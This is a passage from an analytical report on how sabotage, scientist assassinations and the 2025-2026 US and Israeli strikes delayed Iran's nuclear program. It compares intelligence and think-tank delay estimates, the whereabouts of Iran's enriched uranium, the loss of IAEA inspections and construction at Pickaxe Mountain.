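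A delay of 18 months would therefore have to come mostly from slower expansion. This is possible, because Iran was having trouble getting materials for new centrifuges, and every replacement used materials that could have gone into an additional machine. But the stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. If Stuxnet delayed Iran by two years, the program must have been on course to grow much faster.

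### Whether Stuxnet helped Iran

Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet did little damage and may have benefited Iran. She points out that the targeted plant's performance improved every year, including when the worm was supposedly crippling it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes her conclusion that "there was no setback during that period". She acknowledges that output might have grown faster without the worm.

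Measuring the delay requires comparing Iran's actual progress with the progress it would have made without sabotage. Barzashka shows that output did not fall below its earlier level, whereas Albright's institute claims that expansion was slower than it would otherwise have been. Both can be right, but the institute's claim is harder to prove because nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Iran would have installed.

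Barzashka gives two reasons why Iran may have gained more than it lost. The first is that the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix, making future cyberattacks harder. Iran did invest more in cybersecurity, but this did not protect Natanz from other kinds of sabotage, and two explosions damaged the site in 2020 and 2021. Tighter security can also slow a program, because engineers have to check equipment and vet colleagues.

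Her other reason is that foreign governments believed Iran had suffered a major setback, which let Iran advance quietly. But inspectors published Iran's output every few months, and analysts such as Jones used the figures to dispute the setback. Her argument would be stronger if she could show that a government had relaxed its sanctions or demands because of Stuxnet.

### Making engineers doubt themselves

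Sabotage can also persuade a government that its engineers are incompetent. When centrifuges kept breaking at Natanz, Iranian officials fired scientists and temporarily shut down large blocks of machines. One participant in the operation said the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid".

Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, build a mathematical model of this effect. A state values a finished program at V and suffers a cost S from sanctions, which it can escape by giving the program up. Without sabotage, it gives up if it thinks its chance of success is less than S/V. Now suppose that sabotage makes the chance look k times smaller than it is, and that the state believes with probability p that its enemy is incapable of such sabotage. It then gives up whenever its real chance of success is below

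S / (V × (p/k + 1 − p))

The table uses invented numbers, with S/V at 40 percent and sabotage that halves the apparent chance of success (k = 2).

| Target's belief that its enemy can't sabotage it (p) | Target gives up if its real chance is below |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 73 percent |
| 50 percent | 53 percent |
| 10 percent | 42 percent |
| 0 percent | 40 percent, the same as without sabotage |

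In the first row, a state with a 70 percent chance of success abandons a program that it would otherwise have continued. In the last row, the state blames its failures on sabotage and continues. The attacker then gains nothing from sabotage, but it can't safely stop, because the target would go on assuming that sabotage was making its results worse and would become overconfident.

Iran's behavior after 2010 is consistent with the model. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran accused Israel so quickly that the Israeli defense minister, Benny Gantz, replied that not everything that happens in Iran is related to Israel. After a series of missile failures, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage, but he celebrated his scientists rather than firing them. It is uncertain whether the United States had sabotaged those missiles.

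The evidence that self-doubt led Iran to negotiate is weaker. Vićić and her coauthors note that Iran became more willing to talk in the years leading up to 2010, and that the talks led to the 2015 nuclear deal. But sanctions were an obvious reason to negotiate, and Iran knew about Stuxnet well before it agreed to anything. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues that the worm delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a deal, but did not push either side into negotiating. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with the rise in output.

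### The Natanz explosions and 60 percent enrichment

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. According to CFR's *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?*, Iran had hoped to produce many of these machines, so the attack may have reduced its future output more than losing the same number of old ones would have. KSTP's *Iran atomic sites targeted by diplomacy, sabotage* reports that Iran said it would rebuild the plant deep inside a nearby mountain. The attack delayed the work somewhat but led Iran to move it somewhere much harder to reach, even for bombers.

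Another explosion, on April 11, 2021, destroyed the power supply to the underground enrichment halls and damaged centrifuges there, according to USIP's *Israeli Sabotage of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Talks on reviving the 2015 deal had begun in Vienna days earlier. Within a week of the explosion, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, higher than ever before.

The timing suggests the sabotage caused this decision, and Iranian officials presented it that way. The foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promised Israel would "get their answer in more nuclear advancements". He also said the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the talks and that Iran could now fill Natanz with advanced centrifuges.

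But Iran had been expanding enrichment for almost two years by then. Horschig attributes this to the sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 after leaving the nuclear deal. Iran had already reached 20 percent in January 2021, so going to 60 percent was a modest technical step, and a useful one for a government that wanted to pressure the negotiators in Vienna. Zarif's remark about the talks suggests that Iranian officials had this pressure in mind.

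Iran also kept enriching uranium to 60 percent, though it could have stopped after a few kilograms if it had wanted only to respond to an act of sabotage. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

The sabotage therefore probably determined when Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, while the dispute over sanctions was the underlying reason. If Iran would have taken the step later in 2021 anyway, the attack brought it forward by only a few months. If Iran would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent while the talks continued, the attack did much more harm. The talks eventually stalled, but Vićić and her coauthors see little sign that the explosion affected the negotiations.

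### Killing scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, including Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organization the following year. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons program. Israel killed Abbasi-Davani and many others during its open attack in June 2025.

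The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six deaths before 2025 and calls the losses "manageable" for Iran in the long term. Georgia Tech counts ten since 2007. The institute identified 19 scientists killed in June 2025, 11 of them on a list of senior scientists that the Israeli military published. The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives.

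In Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, agrees with what critics of killing scientists often say, that knowledge can't be bombed, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". A physicist can learn from books how an implosion bomb works, but may need years of practice to make one reliable. Managing a large secret project takes experience too. After June 2025, one Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead.

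Secrecy makes know-how easier to lose. The institute thinks only a few people in Iran may have understood the weapons work as a whole. Nine of the 11 men on the Israeli list had worked on the Amad Plan, the weapons program Iran shut down in 2003. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* argues that Iran was quietly advancing its weaponization work before the attack. If so, Israel killed some of these men when Iran needed them most.

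But Iran had been preparing for such losses for two decades. Records that Israel stole from Tehran in 2018 show that the program's leaders planned in 2003 to document their past work and keep their best staff. Several then took university posts, where they trained students whom a revived program could recruit. The 11 men were 60 years old on average, so they had had time to pass on their skills and would soon have needed replacing anyway. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive in June 2025, but Iran may have others.

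Killing scientists can also frighten their colleagues into refusing to work on weapons. During the June 2025 war, Israel warned Iranian scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on a bomb, and offered rewards to informants. If this works, it could slow the program more than the deaths themselves. But scientists have to know they are being hunted, so an attacker trying to intimidate them must give up much of its deniability. A public killing can also create martyrs and strengthen support for the program. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, though legislators had drafted the bill before he died.

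Researchers have not yet measured the delay. Two political scientists have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists. In the Georgia Tech article, they conclude that the practice may delay a weapon but is unlikely to end a program by itself, and might increase a state's desire for a bomb. They do not estimate how long the delay lasts. One of them, Rachel Whitlark, had earlier identified 48 cases and, in the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*, remarked that 48 killings "isn't many" if the strategy works.

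The number may also be low because states try assassination mainly on the hardest cases. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes these plots as acts of desperation by states that see no military or diplomatic alternative. If so, the record may understate how well assassination works, as it may for air strikes.

The effect of killing Iranian scientists is especially hard to assess. The killings of 2010 to 2012 coincided with Stuxnet and tighter sanctions, and those of June 2025 coincided with heavy bombing. Enrichment figures are also a poor measure of the effect, because many of the dead were experts on the weapon itself. Their absence would matter most if Iran tried to build a bomb, and even then it would cause a delay only if weaponization took longer than enriching the uranium.

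## How long the attacks of 2025 and 2026 delayed Iran

In June 2025 Israel moved from sabotage to open bombing, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran had the kind of advanced program that Braut-Hegghammer thought an attack might accelerate. Within days, officials gave public estimates of the delay that ranged from a few months to many years.

The most useful estimate, from American intelligence agencies, is that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb before the 2025 attack and nine to twelve months after it. That is a delay of roughly half a year, and two months of renewed war in 2026 did not lengthen it.

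### What the attackers hit in June 2025

Israel bombed Iran from June 13 to June 24, 2025. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reports that Israel first bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz and killed nuclear scientists, then damaged several buildings at Isfahan and an unfinished reactor at Arak. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

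The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, 2025. According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, American aircraft dropped 12 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal, on Fordow and two more on Natanz. The bombs at Fordow left only six craters because two hit each of six aiming points, apparently ventilation shafts leading down to the plant. At Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into gas for its centrifuges and could convert the gas into metal, American cruise missiles and Israeli strikes hit more than two dozen buildings. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, reportedly told senators that the United States had no weapon able to destroy the deepest parts of the Isfahan site. The missiles may have been meant only to block the tunnel entrances.

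The attacks wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, thought it "extremely unlikely" that any centrifuges had survived at the three sites. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that David Albright's institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out, which left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

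But the attackers did not bomb every site. They left Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex two kilometers south of Natanz, untouched, and Iran kept building there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies it as a possible site for any attempt to rebuild the centrifuge program. Iran had also told the IAEA on June 12 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

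### What the attackers hit in 2026

The war that began on February 28, 2026, was much larger, but most of its targets were unrelated to nuclear weapons. *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French research institute Ifri, counts some 24,000 targets in 40 days. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit air defenses, missile sites, airfields and arms factories. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that the attackers had few valuable nuclear targets left because Iran had made little effort to repair the main sites.

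The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images show damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) also lists damage to a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan and to a centrifuge factory at Karaj, which had already been attacked in June 2025.

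Israel also attacked weaponization sites. The Jerusalem Post describes an attack on Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were developing key components for nuclear weapons. Another target was Taleghan 2, an explosives facility at the Parchin military base. Israel had already destroyed it in October 2024, so Iran had apparently rebuilt it in less than a year and a half.

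### The delay estimates

Davenport's article gives most of the estimates from June and July 2025. *Israel ‘Achieved Its Objectives’ in Iran Operation* (The Algemeiner, 2025) reports the CIA's estimate, and the Miami Herald reports the American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) gives the estimate by Albright's institute.

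| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the program |
| June 25, 2025 | CIA | Years | Time to rebuild several key facilities |
| June 25, 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Late June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | A "matter of months" | Time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
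| July 2, 2025 | Pentagon | "One to two years" | Setback to the program |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 | Time to enrich the uranium and build one bomb |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months, unchanged | Time to enrich the uranium and build one bomb |
| May 2026 | Albright's institute | Low chance of success even in one to two years | Chance of completing a working weapon |

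The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated the shortest delay and had the least time to prepare its report. A critic in PBS's *Analyzing damage to Iran's nuclear program with former arms inspector David Albright* objected that the report appeared about a day and a half after the American attack, although the agency had written that it needed weeks to gather the data. The report also relied partly on intercepted communications. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) cites an Israeli claim that Iranian officers were understating the damage when they reported to their leaders, which would have misled anyone listening in.

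The DIA was probably wrong to think that most of the centrifuges had survived, but its estimate of a "few months" is close to what the American agencies later settled on. The attack added three to nine months to the time Iran needed for a bomb, depending on which ends of the agencies' two ranges one compares. The DIA also thought the enriched uranium had survived, and the uranium affects the date of a first bomb more than the centrifuges do.

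CSIS quotes the Israeli commission as saying that the setback, which Israel put at "many years," could last "if Iran does not get access to nuclear material." Israeli officials believed the uranium was buried at Isfahan and Fordow. The Israeli and DIA estimates therefore rest on different assumptions about what Iran could recover, as well as different assessments of the damage.

None of these figures compares when Iran would get a bomb with and without the attacks. The American figure measures how long Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to, not when or whether it would decide. It also assumes a certain pace of work. If the attack lengthened the job from about four and a half months to ten and a half, the midpoints of the two ranges, Iran could cancel the delay by working 2.3 times as fast as the analysts expected.

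### The two CSIS scenarios

In 2025 CSIS estimated Iran's breakout time, which excludes building the bomb, under two assumptions about its stockpile. Both estimates assume Iran had thousands of hidden centrifuges, which is possible because inspectors have been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021.

| Step | Iran can reach its stockpile | Iran cannot reach its stockpile |
|---|---|---|
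| Starting material | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Uranium enriched to 2 to 5 percent |
| Rebuild centrifuge capacity | Not needed | 6 to 12 months |
| Install cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) | 9 cascades in about 6 weeks | 15 to 20 cascades in 10 to 12 weeks |
| Enrich enough for one bomb | 5 to 10 days | 1 to 2 months |
| Total given by CSIS | 1 to 3 months | At least 6 to 12 months |
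| Steps added up in sequence | About 7 weeks | About 9 to 17 months |

If Iran has the stockpile, the steps would take about seven weeks for one bomb. Enriching all of the 60 percent uranium would take 60 days, rather than the 5 to 10 needed for one bomb, so Iran could have material for nine or ten bombs in about three and a half months. If Iran doesn't have the stockpile, the steps would take longer than CSIS's total unless Iran does some of them at the same time, for example by installing centrifuges as they leave the factory.

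Access to the stockpile accounts for the difference between the two totals. CSIS assumes that Iranian technicians install about 6.3 cascades a month in both scenarios, but they need to install fewer in the shorter one. Uranium at 60 percent has already been through most of the enrichment work, so enriching it further takes fewer machines and less time.

However, most of the extra time goes to rebuilding centrifuge capacity, a step Iran might be able to skip. CSIS estimates that without the stockpile, Iran would spend 6 to 12 months on this step, at a rate of only 75 to 100 centrifuges a month. A cascade in Iran's plants usually has about 170 centrifuges, so 15 to 20 cascades need roughly 2,600 to 3,400. If Iran already has that many in storage, it can start installing them right away and have its material in three to five months.

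Iran would also need three to five months to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium if it could reach the stockpile but had no hidden centrifuges. At CSIS's rate, it could build the 170 machines for a single cascade in about two months. If nine cascades need 5 to 10 days to enrich that much, one cascade should need about 45 to 90 days. So on CSIS's figures, the attackers can count on a long delay only if Iran has both lost its 60 percent uranium and is short of centrifuges.

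*Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* acknowledges that Iran could also skip further enrichment and make a cruder nuclear device directly from 60 percent uranium, although it would be inefficient and too large for a missile. CSIS thinks Iran is unlikely to try this. Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal, and it probably lost the equipment for that at Isfahan.

That loss may help explain why the American estimate rose so much. Before June 2025, Iran needed only a week or two to enrich the uranium, so building the weapon accounted for almost all of the estimated three to six months. If enrichment now took one to three months and the rest of the work took as long as before, Iran would need at most nine months, even if it did one after the other. An estimate of nine to twelve months suggests that analysts also expected the weapon itself to take longer, or thought the uranium would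 be hard to reach. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the location of the uranium hardly mattered, because Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility." But a single bomb requires converting only a few dozen kilograms of uranium, and Iran may be able to do that without rebuilding the plant it lost.

### How "years" and "months" can both be true

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, which is plausible. At 75 to 100 centrifuges a month, Iran would take 18 to 24 years to replace the 22,000 it lost. Iran would recover faster in practice, because it could repair its factories and one advanced centrifuge can enrich as much uranium as several old ones, but it would still need years.

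Ratcliffe was estimating how long Iran would take to rebuild its nuclear program, while the agencies that arrived at nine to twelve months were estimating the time to a first weapon. Iran needs only one or two cascades, not 22,000 centrifuges, to make one bomb from uranium it has already enriched to 60 percent.

The attack may have delayed Iran's first bomb by months and its eleventh by years. The existing stockpile could supply about ten bombs. Iran would have to enrich much more uranium to build an eleventh, and it can't do that on a large scale without new plants. An expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War criticized the DIA for having "focused too narrowly" on breakout time. The criticism is fair if the concern is a large arsenal, but a government that cannot tolerate even one Iranian bomb has good reason to focus on breakout time.

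Analysts still describe Iran's program very differently depending on whether they look at its plants or its uranium. In late June 2025 the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv concluded that Iran was "no longer a nuclear threshold state," according to the Washington Examiner's *The Twelve-Day War, twelve months later*. More than a year later, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quoted Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying that "the capability is largely still there."

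### Where the 60 percent uranium is

The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms. Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched to 20 percent and more than 8 tonnes enriched to 5 percent or less. The agency has not been able to check any of this uranium since.

Iran's foreign minister told Grossi on the first day of the bombing that Iran was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, which Grossi took to mean that Iran had moved it. Israeli officials thought it had stayed where it was. Vice President JD Vance first suggested that Iran had moved the stockpile, but within a week other American officials said it had been at the sites throughout the attack.

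Most of the uranium is probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA believes about half of it was stored there. Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are at Isfahan, as much as 80 kilograms at Fordow, and the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which workers could move without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels.

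According to Ynet, American intelligence agencies believe that Iran can still reach its stockpile of enriched uranium at Isfahan through a narrow access point. On February 6, 2026, three weeks before the second attack, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The site is under constant surveillance, so Iran would risk another attack if it tried to remove the uranium. Neither CSIS scenario quite fits this situation, in which Iran may be able to reach the stockpile but can't easily remove it unseen.

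An attacker also has to find nearly all of the stockpile. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If the United States destroyed or removed nine-tenths of the stockpile, Iran would still have enough for one bomb. The amount that may be at Fordow would be nearly enough for two bombs.

### Why the war of 2026 left the American estimate unchanged

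On May 4, 2026, the Miami Herald reported that American agencies still estimated Iran was nine to twelve months from a bomb. The United States and Israel had then been at war with Iran for two months, though a truce had halted most of the fighting since early April. One of the war's declared aims was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

The newspaper's sources attributed this partly to the American attacks' focus on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, gave the more basic reason that Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs. US officials had considered sending troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan, which would have been dangerous but would have dealt with the problem more directly than further bombing.

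The unchanged estimate also suggests that Iran had made little progress. If it had started building a bomb in July 2025 and worked at the pace the analysts expected, it would have been nearly finished by the following May. Albright's institute saw no sign that Iran had resumed enriching uranium or begun to repair the bombed plants.

The institute, however, believes the war made a difference. It counted at least six nuclear-related sites destroyed in the 2026 attacks and three more that may have been connected with the program. Before June 2025, according to Vilches Arguello, Iran could probably have produced a weapon in less than six months with a high chance of success. The institute now considers the chance of success low even over one to two years, because Iran has lost the equipment and people it needs for the last stages of building a bomb.

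Its argument is sound in principle. If building the weapon takes longer than enriching the uranium, then destroying workshops and test sites should delay the first bomb more than further damage to Natanz would. But satellite images can't show what Iran moved out of a building before the attack, and Iran can restore sites quickly, as it did at Taleghan 2. The American estimate is also too imprecise to show a small delay. If the war had delayed Iran by an extra month, analysts might have given the same range.

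The two estimates may also both be right, if the American figure measures how soon Iran could finish a bomb and the institute's reflects how likely Iran is to produce one that works. A team that could finish in ten months if everything went well might still have only a small chance of success, particularly after losing many of its most experienced scientists. A government that wants a reliable deterrent would care about both the schedule and the odds.

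Rubio and some other officials also defend the 2026 attacks by arguing that destroying Iran's air defenses left it less able to protect its nuclear sites if it tried to build a bomb. Weaker defenses would make it easier for the United States and Israel to interrupt that work, provided they noticed it in time, but would not delay the work itself.

### What earlier forecasts had predicted

In 2011 Kreps and Fuhrmann expected a successful strike to set Iran back by about five years at best. That may turn out to be about how long Iran needs to rebuild, and it agrees with Ratcliffe's "years." But it is about ten times the six-month delay to a first bomb implied by the American estimates.

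The attacks of 2025 and 2026 destroyed far more centrifuges than Iran had in 2011, but they probably delayed it less than an attack in 2011 would have, mainly because the program had changed. In 2011 most of Iran's uranium was enriched to only about 3.5 percent, so Iran still needed working plants to make a bomb, and destroying them would have stopped it. By 2025 it had already done most of the enrichment and stored the uranium in cylinders that it could hide in a tunnel.

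This fits Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that attacks work best early in a program. It also bears out their 2012 doubts about how much bombing Iran would accomplish. The American estimates can't be used to test Braut-Hegghammer's prediction, because she expected the attack to change how hard Iran worked toward a bomb, and the estimates assume that effort stays constant.

### Where the program stood at the end of 2026

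In June 2026, a diplomatic solution briefly seemed possible. The Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft memorandum between the United States and Iran under which Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium. Mixing 60 percent enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium until it falls below 5 percent would undo Iran's enrichment beyond the level of ordinary reactor fuel, though not the larger share of the work, which goes into reaching that level. Even so, dilution would move Iran from the shorter CSIS scenario to the longer one, which the bombing had not reliably done.

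Iran had already proposed this before the war, when the head of its atomic energy organization, Mohammad Eslami, publicly offered in February 2026 to dilute the 60 percent uranium in exchange for full relief from sanctions. The talks then stalled over whether Iran could keep enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel attacked two days after the last round. If the talks would have led to an agreement, the 2026 attack delayed Iran less than the agreement would have. Nobody can tell whether they would have succeeded, given how much the two governments still disagreed.

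The June memorandum did not settle the matter either. On July 10, President Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (Abdalla 2026, *Trump says US will keep talking to Iran but ceasefire is over*). By November the United States and Iran were negotiating quietly, and Trump called further American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

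Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in Iran since June 2025, most recently in September. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency on November 19 that the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

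By early December 2026, almost 18 months after the first attack, Iran's three known enrichment plants were still out of action and there was still no public evidence of a bomb. American intelligence had thought Iran would need less time than that to build one. Iran had therefore either not tried, tried and taken longer than estimated, or hidden its work. The estimates of 2025 don't show which of these happened, and the IAEA can't determine it while the uranium is missing.

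## Whether the attacks made Iran more determined and harder to inspect

Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran don't cover whether the attacks made its leaders want a bomb more, or whether anyone would notice if Iran started building one. By December 2026, Iran was keeping inspectors out of almost all its nuclear sites. It also had a new supreme leader whom American intelligence considered more interested in a bomb than his father had been, though there was no public evidence that he had ordered one.

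### The loss of inspections

Inspectors were seeing less of Iran's program even before 2025. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving early notice of new plants and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access to more places and information. On June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. But inspectors could still enter the main enrichment plants.

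The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. PBS reported in November that inspectors had since visited Bushehr, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran. A later Associated Press report that they had inspected only Bushehr since June 2025 omits the Tehran visits. On November 20 the IAEA's board asked Iran for a full account of its uranium and centrifuges, and Iran canceled the Cairo agreement the same day.

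Inspections partly resumed within five months of the first attack, then broke down again over a diplomatic dispute about the consequences of the bombing, so the attack alone doesn't fully explain their loss. The second attack stopped them completely. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June 2026, but during that reporting period Iran didn't let them into any of the ten other declared facilities that the IAEA lists as undamaged by the 2025 bombing. Over the summer Iran gave them no access anywhere, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On September 9 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China opposed.

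Iran blames the attackers for inspectors' lack of access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Reza Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that war had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the IAEA had been the first to stop inspections. He also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025. According to Murphy, the United States and three European governments replied in November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

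Iran gave a more practical reason that month, arguing that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The fear is reasonable, since Iran's uranium is probably in tunnels that its enemies would like to reach. But a state secretly building a bomb would give the same reason. Iran's refusal is therefore poor evidence of its intentions, although it makes it much harder for other governments to detect a change in them.

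### Bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On September 20, 2026, the Iranian member of parliament Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani submitted an urgent motion to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), arguing that, after two attacks, membership had brought Iran only harm. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee, who said that Iran would not withdraw because higher officials opposed it. He thought Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could be harmful.

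The debate over leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) continued anyway. In November another lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that on November 23 the head of a parliamentary commission said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities.

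The bills show that some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty, but parliament apparently can't make that decision alone. Staying in wouldn't show that Iran has ruled out a bomb. Withdrawal would put every intelligence agency on alert, so a government planning to build a bomb secretly would have good reason to delay leaving. Ardestani's advice resembles what Jafar told Saddam Hussein in 1981, that Iraq should remain a member and deceive the inspectors.

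### The new supreme leader

Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran for 36 years, publicly opposed building nuclear weapons while Iran acquired most of what it would need to make them. Israel killed him on the first day of the 2026 war. On March 8 Iran's senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, and Fortune (2026) described Mojtaba's views as probably more hardline than his father's. Mojtaba issued a statement that month that didn't mention the nuclear program. American officials said they knew little about whether he wanted a bomb, according to ArcaMax.

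By July, American intelligence agencies believed that Mojtaba Khamenei was more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been and that his father's killing had intensified Iran's ambitions, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Late in the Biden administration, officials had thought Iran was looking into a crude device. The agencies now thought its new leader wanted a thermonuclear warhead for a long-range missile. They had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons work.

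There is little evidence of Mojtaba Khamenei's views, and much of it dates from before the war. Since then he has been in hiding and has had limited contact even with other Iranian officials. NDTV's *Mojtaba "More Interested" In Developing Nuclear Weapons Than His Father* reports that he has never publicly supported building a bomb and has less authority than his father had.

If Iran's new leader already wanted a bomb before the war, the attacks put him in charge but did not give him that goal. His father was 86, so Iran would probably have had a new leader within a few years anyway, perhaps the same one. But Israel and the United States killed many other senior officials, and the agencies think the government that replaced them is harder-line. A succession before the attacks, under a more moderate government, might have had a different result.

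Wanting a more advanced weapon might also delay the first one. A thermonuclear warhead needs a fission bomb to set it off, and fitting it on a missile requires much more engineering than a crude device does. If the new leader insists on such a warhead, he could get a bomb later than a less ambitious leader would, even if he wants one more than his father did.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has responded to the attacks most visibly by building at Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex it began after the 2020 explosion at nearby Natanz. Iran says the site is for making centrifuges, but Western intelligence agencies suspect it will also house a secret enrichment plant, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). The tunnels lie up to 100 meters down in granite, deeper than Fordow.

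After June 2025, Iran fenced the site and strengthened several tunnel entrances. That September, when reporters asked about the work, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that satellite images could not show what was happening there and that inspectors should come and see. CSIS pointed out that his government was keeping inspectors out.

In 2026, Iran put its effort into the site that bombs were least likely to destroy. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction there that year than at any earlier point in the site's history. Workers had raised and hardened the entrances, paved the roads inside the site and removed excavated rock. By contrast, in July Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

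American officials also say that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain. Israeli intelligence has reportedly made the same claim, but CSIS could neither confirm nor refute it from the images, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). Hilotin's *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reports that the analysts saw no sign of uranium enrichment at the site.

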